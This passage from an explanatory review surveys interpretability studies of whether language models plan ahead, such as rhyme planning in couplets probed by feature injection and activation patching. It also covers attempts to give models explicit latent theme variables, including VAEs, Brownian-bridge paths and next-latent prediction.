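*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports further support for breadcrumbs. It describes linear maps that use Gemma 2's residual stream to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. These maps relied more on features that help with the next token than on pre-cached features. However, a pre-cached feature may help the model compute a later token without being enough to predict that token on its own. In the sine task, for example, the model needs each stored sine, but a single sine is a poor predictor of the eventual sum. A linear map to future tokens could therefore miss some of the preparation that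 matters.

### The carrot couplet

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme, and the model must write several words before reaching it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

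The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to "rabbit". The important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, and these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

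The researchers then changed these features in the original model:

| Change at the line break | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Inject "green" or "rabbit" in 25 other poems | The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases |

Suppressing the "rabbit" features also removed the comparison leading up to the word. The tracing suggests this happened because those features promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". Injected words also changed whole lines. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected goal overrode the rhyme with "light". In the carrot couplet, suppressing the candidates and injecting "green" changed the last word only when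 done at the line break.

The carrot couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The injections show that Haiku can write towards a goal that researchers supply, but not how often it sets one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether Haiku had no plan in the other poems or they failed to find it with their features. One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

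The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The substitute model reproduces the original model imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. The suppression and injection results are more reliable than the traced circuit because they come from the original model.

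### Do larger models plan more?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In their simplest test, the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before a word it hadn't yet written. All the models usually got "a" right, but the two smallest never chose "an". The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the other two were in between.

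In that largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features for saying "an". Setting the planning features to zero made models worse at the "an" cases they had got right. Multiplying the features by five made models much better at the cases they had got wrong, even the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These changes had almost no effect on "a", which a model can get right simply because it is the more common article. When the researchers kept all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so the "accountant" features must work partly through the features for "an".

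The largest model did some planning when writing couplets, though only over a very short distance. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and injected those for a new one. The model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is substantial given that it normally rhymed only about 60% of its couplets.

To test for backward planning, they took second lines written with and without the injected rhyme and removed the last word of each. If the model had written a line to fit the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to complete that line with it. But with the new rhyme injected, the model was about equally likely to use it in either line. The circuits suggest that the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then cause the models to use the first line to choose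 the rhyme.

Some circuits in the largest model contained plans for a phrase of a few words. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during simple children's stories, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write a whole phrase that suited the word. These features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and the results were sensitive to how strongly the researchers activated them.

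Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up easier ways of lowering the loss. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" during training still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". This may also explain why models fail to look ahead on path-finding tasks.

### Planning in some tasks, improvising in others

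The same model may plan in one task and improvise in another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a particular later token and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between the two, and removes the later token from the output.

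Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met these criteria. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

The researchers also examined 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve. It planned in some and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature was already promoting the "1" needed several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, a feature for "sort" led the model to name the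 list of digits it would then sort. Without the feature, the model began a different program.

These criteria have a weakness. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place left for the "1", so the later token disappears partly because the next token changed. The case for planning therefore depends on the feature having promoted "1" in particular. In a third example, the model wrote a formula containing n + 2, and the researchers traced the plan for the "2" to the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. It's hard to see how the model could have chosen a formula after a single layer of attention. Suppressing the feature may instead have disrupted how the model processed the task description. The "sort" feature was in a much later layer, where a plan is more plausible.

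Nainani and colleagues compared this instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved the tasks that involved improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still showed signs of planning, so they conclude that tuning improved an ability the base model already had.

### Where does the rhyme come from?

If Haiku stores its candidates at the line break, other models might do the same. Ma and Rui tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, but in ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result didn't reflect a general ability to see ahead.

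They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. One prompt might end its first line in "fright" and another in "fear". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced its activations at one position with those from the second, then counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". Replacing the activations in every layer at once had these effects:

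| Model | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly affected the rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it depended on the line break instead. Five attention heads moved most of the information from the word to the line break. Patching only this route produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, so they are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

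In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could therefore find the coming rhyme at a position that the model barely used, which supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to decoding. The models might still plan, but keep the plan at the first line's rhyme word. Patching that word can't show whether they do, because it changes what the first line appears to end with, and even a model that improvised would then switch to the new rhyme.

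Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) claim in *What's the Plan?* that planning is universal among the 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words between "above" and the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

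They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models complete the rest. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the words before it must have made it more likely. Planning could cause this, but so could subject matter. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about darkness and stars, which might end in "light" without any plan. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison partly avoids this problem because both of its second lines follow the same first line. The evidence for backward planning in that comparison was weak.

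*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tests whether four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights plan rhymes at the line break, as Haiku does. Injecting a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin also replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Because the models are far smaller than Haiku, Jacopin concludes that the results limit where Anthropic's finding applies but don't refute it. But small size can't explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

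### What fluent text can do without

If a model needed to plan ahead to write fluently, suppressing its representations of upcoming ideas should ruin its fluency. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this on larger Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the residual stream that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. They call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. It contains ideas the model is ready to put into words, typically involves about 25 directions at a time, and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

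The J-space can hold a plan. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "fight" at the start of the next line and ended that line with "coming fight". When researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with one of "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

The main test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. On most ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions changed relatively little. Even the strongest version of the test barely affected its ability to judge sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions or extract answers from a passage. But the model became much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, writing sonnets and reasoning in several steps.

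The predictions on ordinary text that failed often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. The model still wrote a plausible but generic continuation. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

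A model therefore doesn't seem to need the J-space to write grammatical sentences in the right language. Anthropic goes somewhat further in its summary of the work, saying that Claude without its J-space interacts normally but lacks its higher-order abilities. But removing J-space directions from only some of the layers slightly lowered the graded quality of stories, and removing more directions, or removing them from later layers, tended to make responses incoherent. A model without its J-space might thus follow the sentence about Marta's bakery with a good sentence about bread, but lose track of why she left.

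The method also identifies only ideas that correspond to single tokens. The suppression could leave intact a plan that takes a whole phrase to express, so fluent text may still depend on plans outside the J-space.

### Is a plan a hidden theme?

A document's author settles its hidden theme before a reader begins to infer it. When a model writes a couplet, the line isn't finished, so there is no existing ending to infer, and the ending depends partly on the model's own sampling steps. The same formula still gives the next word's probability in both cases, as a sum over hidden themes for the document and over the line's possible last words for the couplet.

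Suppose that, at the line break, Haiku has a 60% chance of ending the next line with "rabbit" and a 40% chance of ending it with "habit". Suppose also that "like" follows "His hunger was" in half of the lines that end in "rabbit" and in 5% of those that end in "habit". The probability of "like" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Once the sampling step picks "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.32, or 94%. As with themes, we can't tell from the output alone whether the model first chose an ending at random and then wrote towards it.

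An ordinary transformer can't make such a random choice at the line break. Its calculations before the first sampling step are the same each time it receives the prompt, so at that point it can't choose "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in the next. It can only make one of them more likely, and the words sampled afterward determine which ending it writes. If the model always writes its most probable token, the ending is fixed from the start. Models with an explicit plan variable can avoid this limit by drawing the plan at random before the first word.

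Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which looks more like a set of weighted candidates than a decision. We don't know whether the strength of each feature matches the probability of its ending. Lindsey and colleagues could check this, because they used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often different endings occurred.

A plan also differs from an inferred theme in that later text doesn't correct it when it is wrong. A reader who mistakes a travel article for a recipe will soon come across words that don't fit. But if Haiku's activations overstate the chance of "rabbit", the model writes more lines about rabbits.

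## What happens when a hidden theme is built into the model?

Researchers can give a model a separate variable for the theme, draw its value before the first word, and let every word depend on it. If models drift off topic because they lack such a variable, adding one should make their text more coherent.

### One vector for a whole sentence

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a hidden theme into a language model using a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a complete sentence x and outputs a probability distribution q(z | x) over a vector z, which should capture properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style. The decoder predicts each word from z and the words before it. To generate a new sentence, the model draws z from a fixed prior distribution p(z) and runs only the decoder.

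Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over vectors drawn from q. The first term, called reconstruction, rises when z helps the decoder predict the sentence. The KL term is the price of the information in z. It is zero if the encoder outputs the prior whatever the sentence, and it grows as the encoder's output becomes more specific. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each training sentence its own isolated code, and a randomly drawn z would probably match none of them. The whole expression is never higher than log p(x), the model's log probability for the sentence when it doesn't know z.

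In almost every straightforward training run, the KL term went to zero and the decoder ignored z, a failure called posterior collapse. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that the same problem made different draws of z produce nearly identical sentences.

### Why the decoder ignores the variable

Suppose half of all documents are recipes and half are travel articles, and z records only which kind a document is. If the encoder puts all its probability on one kind, the KL term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the decoder no longer has to infer the theme.

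A decoder without z can infer the theme from the first few words. Since p(x) is at least half of p(x | recipe), not knowing that a document is a recipe adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the loss over the entire document, however long it is. Including the variable therefore removes at most 0.69 nats from the loss but adds 0.69, so at best the total stays the same. If the encoder is imperfect, the total rises.

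Posterior collapse happens because the earlier words already carry the information z would supply, so a decoder that can extract it from them gains nothing from a second copy. The collapse is therefore not evidence that text lacks themes. Bowman and colleagues also describe how training makes it worse. Early on, z is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it, and the encoder then receives almost no signal about what to encode in z.

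They tested what happens when the decoder can't see the earlier words. The average loss per test sentence, in nats, was:

| Decoder | Without z | With z | KL part of the loss with z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees no earlier words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The losses with z are upper bounds, so z could give a small gain in the first row that these figures don't show. The variable clearly helps only in the second row, where nothing else carries the information. Bowman and colleagues also found it useful for filling gaps in a sentence, because a model that reads in one direction can't easily use the known words after the gap.

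Even the 2 nats in the first row required measures such as gradually raising the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 during training (annealing) and hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) proposes controlling the size of the KL term directly. *Improve Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation with Discrete Latent Bottleneck* (2020) instead forces the information through discrete codes, and warns that annealing may make a model worse at assigning probabilities to text. All of these methods push information into z, so finding it there afterwards doesn't show that the decoder needed it.

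### A vector that changes with each sentence

A single vector per sentence isn't enough to make a paragraph coherent, so Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*, let each sentence's vector depend on the previous vector and on all the earlier sentences. They compared this model with a plain one without these vectors.

One test was to put the shuffled sentences of 984 Wikipedia paragraphs back in order, scored by a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect order and 0 means chance. The model with the hidden theme variable scored 0.256 and the plain model 0.226, which corresponds to about 63% and 61% of sentence pairs in the right order. Access to more context could explain this small gain, because the plain model scored each sentence using only its neighbours, while the variable added information from everything before it. A transformer already has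 access to that earlier text without such a variable.

In another test, the models continued a text and a trained classifier judged whether a person or a machine had written the continuation. With one generated sentence, the classifier was wrong 17.4% of the time for the model with the variable and 12.0% for the plain one. With three sentences, the figures were 5.4% and 3.9%. The variable's relative advantage didn't grow with the length of the text, although a variable for the theme should matter more in longer text.

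### A path to a chosen ending

Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, gave the model a destination as well. Their system, Time Control, assigns every sentence a vector and assumes that the vectors follow a Brownian bridge, a random path with a fixed start z₀ and end z_T. At step t of T, the vector has

mean (1 − t/T) z₀ + (t/T) z_T and variance t(T − t)/T

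The expected position moves steadily from start to end, and the variance around it is largest in the middle. On a path of 10 steps, the variance is 0.9 after the first step and 2.5 halfway.

The researchers trained the encoder on sets of three sentences, taken in order from one document. The encoder learned to place the middle sentence closer to its expected position on the path than it placed sentences from other documents. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict each token from the earlier tokens and the current sentence's vector. To generate a text, the system samples a start, an end and a path between them, and GPT-2 produces the sentences using the vectors along that path.

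The paper first reported large gains from this. In a revised version, Wang and colleagues explain that the original code hadn't used the goal during generation. They reran the experiments both with the path and with the starting vector repeated for every sentence. The table shows the percentage by which section lengths (or turn lengths, in conversations) deviated from normal when the models had to write past the natural end of a text. Lower is better, and the ranges cover three vector sizes.

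| Text | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Path | Constant vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant conversations | 81.7 | 21.5–41.9 | 8.6–15.6 |
| Cinema-ticket conversations | 108.5 | 53.5–69.8 | 30.2–37.4 |
| How-to articles | 10.6 | 8.5–13.5 | 10.3–13.4 |

The constant vector did better than the path on both kinds of conversation, though it does not move toward an endpoint. It also contains little information about the particular text, because the system draws it from a distribution fitted to opening sentences. The gains over GPT-2 must therefore come mostly from fine-tuning with the vectors, which Wang and colleagues suspect acts as a regulariser. One could test this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with random vectors in the same input.

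On city articles of normal length, section lengths deviated by 9.9% for GPT-2 and by 13.1% to 28.1% for the path versions, with wide error margins. No method was consistently best at keeping sections in the right order. Section length is also a crude measure of coherence, since a story can have chapters of the usual length even if it stops mentioning its main character.

### Taking the earlier tokens away

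If a decoder ignores the variable because it can read the earlier tokens, a more drastic solution is to remove its access to them. Ruffenach (2025), in *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model*, built a decoder that outputs all tokens at once from a path of vectors, one per token. Any agreement between tokens then has to come from the path. In one version each vector depended on the earlier ones, and in the other the vectors were independent.

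On a small Wikipedia corpus, every text from the version with independent vectors ended in a loop at lengths of 2,048 tokens and above, while the version with linked vectors produced no such loops up to 3,072 tokens. But the linked version still scored poorly on a larger corpus, where Ruffenach used GPT-2 to measure the output's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would cause the same average uncertainty. Its perplexity was about 162,600, compared with 109 for a small transformer. A uniform guess among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000.

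Ruffenach attributes this to a bias, since GPT-2 predicts one token at a time and the new model doesn't. That explanation is unconvincing because people don't write by sampling from next-token probabilities either, yet GPT-2 assigns their text far lower perplexities. GPT-2's score doesn't show that the transformer wrote well, however, because the transformer's output on the small corpus consisted largely of loops, which are easy to predict. That transformer was a deliberately weak baseline, trained for 5,000 steps on blocks of 64 tokens.

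The new model's perplexity of 2.25 on the small corpus is misleading for another reason, and Ruffenach warns against comparing it with the transformer's 24. The 2.25 measures how well the decoder recovers tokens from a path that the encoder computed from those same tokens. That takes about 0.8 nats per token, but the path adds at least another 8 nats, while the transformer's full loss was 3.18 nats. The new model's total is only an upper bound on its loss, but it gives no reason to think that the model predicts text better than the transformer.

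### Predicting the next hidden state

More recent work leaves the transformer intact and changes how it trains. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network f that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The transformer learns to make these predictions accurate while also predicting tokens. If both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains everything the past reveals about the future. We can get the probabilities of the next token from hₜ, then get hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and that token, and so on to the end of the text. Teoh and colleagues call such a vector a belief state, although it only has to support the right predictions, not list the probabilities of hidden states. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that hₜ is a belief state, because the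 model can use attention to look up an earlier token later instead of summarising it in hₜ.

The extra network isn't needed when the model generates text, so any improvement must come from the additional training signal, not from a new variable or more computation per token. The researchers also compared the method with multi-token prediction, which provides extra supervision by training a model to predict several future tokens instead of vectors. On arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, the plain transformer solved 33.1%. When the extra predictions reached only one step further, predicting vectors raised this to 54.8% and predicting tokens to 39.2%. With eight steps, predicting vectors gave 58.7% and predicting tokens 57.3%, so either kind of extra supervision provides most of the gain at that distance.

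Predicting vectors had a clearer advantage on the star-shaped graphs where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed. This method found the right path nearly 100% of the time on all three graph sizes, and none of the others did. The prompt had always contained the necessary information, so the new objective must have helped the models learn to use it.

The results on ordinary text are much weaker. In probing tests after training on short children's stories, the vectors were better than a plain transformer's for predicting tokens up to 20 places ahead, but these tests did not measure how coherent the stories were. Models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, had an average benchmark accuracy of 59.21% with the method and 58.82% without it. Their perplexity on similar text was slightly worse with the method, at 10.88 compared with 10.52. The accuracy gain disappeared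 when the extra predictions reached only one step ahead.

### When does a predicted vector suffice?

In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) works out what a small error in predicting the next vector guarantees. If the past affects the next-token probabilities only through a short list of numbers, a vector that keeps those numbers is enough for ideal next-token prediction. But a vector that never changes is perfectly predictable and contains no information about the text, so accurate prediction of the vector doesn't by itself show that the vector is useful. A decoder that relies on a constant vector can do no better than guess from overall word frequencies, whereas in posterior collapse the decoder still predicts well without the variable. Teoh and colleagues avoid the constant vector by also training on next tokens.

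The opposite guarantee fails too. A model can predict tokens perfectly while part of its vector, which has no effect on the next token, drifts at random. The drift does no harm while the model keeps reading real tokens, but it accumulates when a system feeds its predicted vectors back in without writing any text. Take a single number that follows

zₜ₊₁ = a zₜ + noise

with a noise variance of 1. The best prediction has an expected squared error of 1 after one step. With a = 0.9, the error is 4.29 after eight steps and never exceeds 5.26. With a = 1, it is 8 after eight steps and keeps growing. Hong doesn't measure how much trained language models drift.

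Teoh and colleagues' method for faster generation gives a rough idea of how soon the small network's predictions drift. The small network drafts several tokens by running on its own predicted vectors, and the full transformer then checks them. With the better of the two models, the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens at a time for Wikipedia text and 2.8 for code. Because of this check, drift slows generation but doesn't make the text less coherent.

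### Concepts and latent thoughts

Other systems use vectors that stand for larger units of meaning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) groups Large Concept Models (2024) and CoCoMix (2025) with methods that generate continuous vectors instead of tokens or alongside them. A Large Concept Model predicts a vector for the whole next sentence. CoCoMix trains a language model to predict concepts found in another model's activations and to mix those predictions into its own activations. Latent thought models, also from 2025, are closer to a variational autoencoder. They infer a set of vectors for each text through repeated optimisation, and a transformer generates the text from those vectors.

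All three systems add more than a hidden variable. A Large Concept Model depends on a sentence encoder trained beforehand, CoCoMix learns from a second model, and a latent thought model does extra computation to infer its vectors. So a plain transformer with the same number of weights and training tokens is not a sufficient baseline. A stricter baseline would be the same system trained with each text given a different text's vectors. If that system wrote just as coherently, the information in the vectors couldn't be the reason for any improvement.

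### Does it matter that few models are built this way?

Wyatt and colleagues say next-token prediction is still the main way to train and run language models. They blame it for poor planning and loss of coherence in long outputs, but also cite evidence that transformers already represent units larger than a token. If so, explicit variables may see limited use because they are redundant, as posterior collapse suggests.

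It is weak evidence, though, because developers have other reasons to avoid them. They usually compare models by next-token loss, and on that measure a theme variable can at best match a decoder that infers the theme well. Some alternatives also take a lot of computation. Teoh and colleagues left an earlier method for learning belief states out of their 1.3-billion-weight experiments for this reason. Tests of section lengths and multiple-choice questions could also easily miss the benefit of a variable that made long novels more consistent.
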